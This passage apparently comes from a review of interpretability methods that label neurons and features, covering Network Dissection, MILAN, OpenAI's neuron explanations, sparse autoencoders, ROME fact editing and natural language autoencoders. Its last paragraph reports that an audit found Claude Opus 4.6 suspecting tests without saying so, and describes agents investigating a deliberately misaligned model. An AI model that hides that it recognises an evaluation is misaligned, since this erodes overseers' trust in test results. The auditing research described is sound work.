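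The researchers ablated these text units one at a time, starting with those that mattered least for accuracy on images like the training ones. Removing 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, a little under half of the drop the text had caused. They had to test on the misleading images to find that 13 was the best number to remove. With only ordinary validation images, they would have removed eight units and gained 3.1 points. Applying the same procedure to all units, not just the text units, gained less than one point, so the descriptions did help to find the right units.

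### What top activations cannot show

A rough description can be enough to pick out text units. Judging its accuracy is harder, because that depends on the images that do not activate the unit as well as those that do. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a hypothetical "pet" unit that is active for images of two dogs and a cat, but not for images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

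| Label | Share of active images that fit the label (recall) | Share of images fitting the label that are active (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the right label for a neuron is "pet", the label "animal" also has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" also have perfect precision. Of the three measures, only IoU is highest for "pet" alone.

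Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks for scores that rate labels. Both start from a correct label and a record of which inputs it applies to. The Missing Labels Test randomly removes half of those inputs from the record, which makes the label too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random inputs until the record has twice as many, which makes the label too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests, and they required this for more than 90% of units.

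IoU fell for 94% of units in the first test and for almost all in the second. Recall fell for 99% in the first but cannot fall in the second, because it ignores every input that does not activate the unit. Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests, including IoU and the ordinary correlation coefficient. Passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a score is good.

So the IoU that Network Dissection uses to choose labels passes, but the 2017 check by human raters fails because the raters saw only the most active patches, which amounts to measuring recall.

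MILAN has the same limitation. If a unit's top 15 images all show text on screens, the unit may respond only to text on screens, to any text, or to any lit screen. The exemplar set could be identical in all three cases. PMI does not distinguish these cases, because $p(d)$ measures how often people write a phrase, not how the unit responds to other images. PMI favours the more specific phrase whether or not the unit is that specific. Comparing MILAN's descriptions with human ones does not expose the problem either, because people described the same 15 images.

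Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, calling the descriptions "partial and potentially noisy characterizations of neuron function". Compositional Explanations also uses only the highest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco's *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) addressed this by dividing each unit's activations into several ranges and finding a formula for each.

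### How MILAN compares with later methods

Most later methods use large pretrained models instead of descriptions collected for the purpose. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and needs a list of words but no human markings on the images. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and CLIP-Dissect gives the unit the word whose scores best match the unit's activations.

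Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compared such methods over all images instead of only the top ones. They used a model called SigLIP to estimate how well a label fitted each image, and computed the correlation between these estimates and the unit's activations. They then had people judge the labels from the five best single-concept methods. The table shows some results for a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on objects.

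| Method | Source of the label | Correlation (SigLIP) | Correlation (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Phrase written from the top images | 0.092 | not tested |
| Network Dissection | Concept with the highest IoU | 0.124 | not tested |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language model's summary of captions for top images | 0.153 | 0.158 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Word matched to activations by CLIP | 0.190 | 0.150 |
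| Linear Explanations | Concept fitted to the whole range of activations | 0.241 | 0.178 |

Network Dissection scores higher than MILAN here, the reverse of the BERTScore result. The two tests used different networks, but the reversal would make sense if MILAN is better at describing a unit's top images and worse at predicting the rest of its behaviour. Linear Explanations had an advantage in the SigLIP column because SigLIP also helped choose its labels, but it also ranked first with human judges. Even its correlation of 0.241 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in activations.

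The ranking may not hold for other networks. Broden has few of the animal species that a network trained on ImageNet learns to distinguish, so Network Dissection might do better on scene networks or in earlier layers.

Newer methods also test the labels they propose. In *LINE* (2026), Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues use a language model to propose labels and an image generator to illustrate them. The unit's activations on those images then guide the next proposals. The search starts with the names of ImageNet's classes, but for 25% of units on average, the winning label was not on that list. This is a rough measure of what a method loses by using a fixed list.

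Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, also used generated images to test existing methods. They counted how often an image made from a unit's label activated the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary images did. The rate was 46% for MILAN, 45% for Network Dissection and 55% to 58% for CLIP-Dissect. An ordinary image would pass 1% of the time, so MILAN's labels do carry information. Their own method reached 86%, partly because it discards labels that do badly on this measure. The test has the opposite bias to recall, because it can pass labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all pets, images of dogs will activate it, so the label "dog" passes.

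A label can also depend on which images the researchers used. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, resampled the image set 100 times and labelled the units again each time. Network Dissection's labels changed less than CLIP-Dissect's, possibly because Network Dissection uses the location of the activity within each image. Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels that together cover at least 95 of the 100 runs, instead of a single label.

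A unit's activation can depend on a feature being absent, which its top images don't show. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer of a VGG-19 and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. A random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, but a patch chosen from the images that activated the unit least lowered it to 0.94. In a ResNet-50, some units that respond to one dog breed were suppressed by features of a similar breed, which may help the network tell the two apart.

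The NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas does not capture this suppression. When Hesse and colleagues tested units with a NOT in their formula by pasting in a patch showing the excluded concept, the average activation was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for a random patch. "NOT blue" in a formula means that the unit's active regions rarely overlap with blue ones, which can be true even if blue has no effect on the unit.

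## What did language-model interpretability take from this work?

Some later work on language models is by the same MIT researchers, some uses a method that its authors credit to them, and some follows a similar idea without crediting them. A similar idea is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who has to label thousands of neurons is likely to start with the inputs that activate them most. The best-documented link is in experiments that edit a network, rather than in the labels.

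### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its neurons outputs one activation per token. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure in class notes from Bau's lab:

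1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and find the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 top texts with the activation at each token, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, the explanation and some text without activations. It predicts an activation for each token.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

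IoU can score only concepts that people have already marked in the images. In the OpenAI procedure, a simulator uses the explanation to predict where the neuron will be active, so any phrase can be scored, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong. MILAN also writes free text, but it never checks a phrase against inputs beyond the top images.

Bills and colleagues also proposed a causal score. They replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, $s(x)$, and measure how much the model's predictions $m(x)$ change. They compare this with the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation $\mu$:

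$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[D(m(x, n = s(x)),\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x[D(m(x, n = \mu),\, m(x))]}$$

$D$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average. Calculating this score takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

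Most explanations scored poorly. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI reported scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of these neurons as "not very interesting". GPT-4's explanations were worse than human-written ones, and scores fell as the model being explained got larger.

The procedure Bills and colleagues used looks like MILAN with a better test at the end, but there is little evidence that they took it from MILAN. Their contributions statement credits Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons and William Saunders with simulation and scoring. None of the authors came from the MIT group.

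### What happened when others tested the explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. To see whether each neuron responded to what its explanation described, they had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether those tokens fit the explanation.

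On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the strings that fit GPT-4's explanations of them (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons (recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Randomly paired neurons and explanations scored zero on a combined measure, so the explanations do carry information. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the strongest activations.

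A high simulation score can hide errors in an explanation because researchers usually compute it on only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half the explanation is wrong, but the error shows only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. This top-and-random scoring also fails the 2025 sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues.

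Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses neurons in the way the neurons' explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from that sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran such swaps on groups of neurons for tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations followed the concept closely had a much larger effect. No swap of a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

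In the vision results, by contrast, removing a single unit could sharply lower a classifier's accuracy on one class. But the swap is a harder test, because it has to carry the right content from one sentence into another, while removing a unit only has to damage recognition.

Some explanations are also too vague to test. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and one, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether question marks count. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may be better for writing explanations. Mu and Andreas had already described neurons with logical formulas, though these could only use concepts from a fixed list.

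### From neurons to learned features

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no good short explanation, even if a very capable model writes it. Bills and colleagues therefore searched for directions (weighted mixes of neurons) that are easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to raise the explanation's score, and repeated. According to Atkinson and Feucht, directions found this way in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Part of this gap arises because the search optimises the score.

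One explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features to represent. It can place the features 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then changes with all three features and the second with two, so no single-feature label fits either neuron. If only one feature is active at a time, the two activations together still identify it.

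A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active it is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training rewards a close match while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. It doesn't require labelled concepts, unlike Net2Vec, in which Fong and Vedaldi learned a combination of units for each concept.

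This weakens the assumption that the neuron is the right thing to label, but it does not contradict the rotation experiment, which compared neurons only with random directions. Sparse autoencoders search for directions that are better than both. They address the same question as the MIT work, but that does not show that the MIT work influenced them. Atkinson and Feucht instead name a 2021 study that learned sparse features from the language model BERT as a precursor of Anthropic's sparse autoencoders.

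The features still need labels, and there are far more of them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues (2025) work on methods for writing and scoring explanations at this scale. They estimate that models the size of Llama 3.1 70B or 405B could have hundreds of millions of features, if not billions.

Labels can still be too broad even with better units. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" also covers many cases in which the feature is inactive, and simulation scoring may barely penalise it. Paulo and colleagues add an intervention-based score, which assesses a feature by how the output changes when they alter it. This score accounts for some features that descriptions of the input miss.

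### Editing a layer as a memory

The MIT group had itself moved away from single units by 2020, in its work on image generators. GAN Dissection switched units on and off to change one image at a time. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed a generator's weights so that every later image followed a new rule, such as trees growing out of church towers.

They treated a layer as a memory of key-value pairs. In one layer, a key is the list of 512 activations at one position in the image, and its value is the pattern that the layer produces around that position. Multiplying the key by the layer's weight matrix $W$ approximately retrieves the value, $\mathbf{v} \approx W\mathbf{k}$. Because a key involves all 512 units, no unit needs a meaning of its own.

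To change a rule, the researchers assign a new value $\mathbf{v}_*$ to a key $\mathbf{k}_*$ while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ hold the existing keys and values, the new matrix $W_1$ has to minimise $\lVert V - W_1K \rVert^2$ subject to $W_1\mathbf{k}_* = \mathbf{v}_*$. The solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^T, \qquad C = KK^T$$

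where $W_0$ is the old matrix and $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ is a vector chosen to produce the new value exactly. The change is "rank-one" because all its rows are multiples of a single vector, $C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$.

The matrix $C$ records which keys are common, and using its inverse reduces the change to their outputs. Suppose a layer has stored the key (1, 0) nine times and (0, 1) once, and the new key is (1, 1). Then $C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$ is (1/9, 1). With this direction, the output for the new key changes by the full amount, and the output for the common key (1, 0) changes by a tenth of that. With (1, 1) as the direction, the common key's output would have changed by half the full amount.

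Bau and colleagues compared this edit with GAN Dissection on a church generator that had learned to draw watermarks like those on stock photographs.

| Change to the generator | Images with a watermark in the middle, out of 1,000 | Images with a watermark at the bottom, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

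Zeroing 60 units also began to distort the rest of the image. The rank-one edit still relied partly on the older method, because its target was an image from which zeroing 30 units had removed a watermark.

Other researchers openly adopted the method. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) adapts it to classifiers, for example so that a network that already recognises cars also recognises cars with wooden wheels. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also uses rank-one editing to correct classifiers.

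### From church towers to facts

Bau and colleagues ended the 2020 paper by naming GPT-3 among the models whose rules people might want to rewrite. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) rewrote facts in smaller GPT models. Bau shares first authorship with Kevin Meng, then at CSAIL, and the paper credits the 2020 work for its method of inserting a new key and value. It also thanks Torralba for discussions and financial support.

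The researchers first used a method called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In a second run, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which made "Seattle" less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activations at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carry information about the fact.

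Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one layer's state at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the middle layers' MLPs, the parts of a language model that process each token separately.

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) then treats the second weight matrix of one such MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the average activation inside the MLP at the subject's last token, taken over several contexts. The value is a vector that makes the model predict the new answer with little change to its other predictions about the subject. ROME inserts the fact in a single step, using the formula from the image-generator work.

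Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit should work for the original wording and for paraphrases, without changing what the model says about similar subjects. The table gives the share of prompts on which GPT-2 XL passed each test. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three shares.

| Method | New fact | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Overall |
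|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Knowledge Neurons selects individual neurons linked to a fact and changes their weights, but it barely improves on making no edit. ROME changes only one fact at a time and in one direction, so editing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's landmarks. Human raters found text from a model edited with ROME more consistent with the new fact, but less fluent, than text from a model edited with a constrained form of fine-tuning.

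### Finding a fact and editing it are different problems

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as confirmation that the model stores facts there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this claim on 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. For each one, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well ROME worked when applied to that layer.

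At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME normally edits, yet editing ROME's usual layers still worked.

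ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. When they designed a version of the task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing did relate to success, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose.

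ROME still works as an editing method, but the finding removes one argument for its account of where facts are stored, since an edit can succeed in a place where the fact does not seem to be. Users can therefore skip the tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which covers edits to moral judgements in language models, applies ROME at a software library's default layer.

### Language models as experimenters

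Work on language models also influenced work on vision networks. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) used a language model that can process images to run experiments on vision networks. Hernandez, Andreas and Torralba are also co-authors, so the paper continues the MILAN team's own work. On the agent's MIT CSAIL project page, they cite Huang and colleagues for the criticism that automatic labels are one-shot guesses with low precision.

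The agent, called MAIA, can look up the images that most activate a unit, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones and record the results. This lets it test hypotheses about a unit, which MILAN could not do. For example, if a unit's top images all show dogs in snow, MAIA can generate images of dogs on grass and of snow without dogs, check which ones activate the unit, and revise its hypothesis.

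The researchers compared MAIA with MILAN and with people using the same tools. They had GPT-4 write image prompts from each description, some meant to activate the unit and some unrelated. A good description should lead to a large difference in activation between the two kinds of prompt. They also built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Atkinson and Feucht report that human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to those written by people.

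Schwettmann later left MIT for Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems, where Meng also worked. There the two co-wrote *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.05 each. The team states that it builds on the work of Bills and colleagues. It cites MILAN and MAIA as precedents for open-ended descriptions, and Network Dissection as one of the precedents for using top activations.

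Like MILAN, the Transluce system writes many candidate descriptions and keeps the best, but it ranks them by how well they predict activations. For one neuron, the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The team described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately because the two can mean different things. One neuron, for example, is strongly positive on mentions of the east coast and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

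On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for an expert, who was one of the authors. The system could choose from 25 candidates per neuron, while the expert tried about three. The test used mostly top activations, so a high score is weak evidence about the rest of a neuron's behaviour.

Choi and colleagues chose neurons over sparse-autoencoder features because neurons were useful enough and didn't require training an autoencoder. They also think neurons are worth studying even if superposition is real, because some "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and such overlaps might help explain a model's errors.

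### Translating activations into text

Newer tools describe the whole list of activations at one token, so researchers don't have to choose between neurons and features. Several use a language model trained to answer questions about activations, with examples for which researchers already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. Their motive resembles the one behind the move from Network Dissection to MILAN. A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only as a mix of features from a fixed set, and someone still has to interpret each feature (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

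The method trains two copies of the model under study. The first turns a layer's activations at one token, $\mathbf{h}$, into a text $z$, and the second, $\mathrm{AR}$, tries to rebuild $\mathbf{h}$ from $z$ alone. Training reduces the average error $\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Bills and colleagues scored an explanation by how well it predicted one neuron's activations, whereas this method uses the text to predict every activation in the layer at that token.

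This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and penalising drift away from that style. The texts still contain false details. For example, the text for a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Themes are more reliable than details, as are claims that recur over neighbouring tokens.

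Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the texts in other ways. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the text suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to replace the rabbit theme with a mouse theme, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed in about half of the attempts. In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the texts showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

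Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu worked on both this method and the OpenAI explanations of 2023. The paper's discussion of related work does not mention MILAN, so the connection to the MIT group is again a similarity of ideas. Bau and Wu both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which shows that the two groups are in contact but not that a method passed between them.

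Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model suspected a test without saying so. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these readings indirectly. The tool's texts mentioned a suspected test more often for evaluation transcripts than for real use, and less often once the researchers had made the test inputs more realistic. The researchers consider the tool especially suited to auditing, where it can suggest hypotheses to test by other means. In one trial, automated agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines at finding the cause of the misalignment, and could succeed without access to the training data that caused it.
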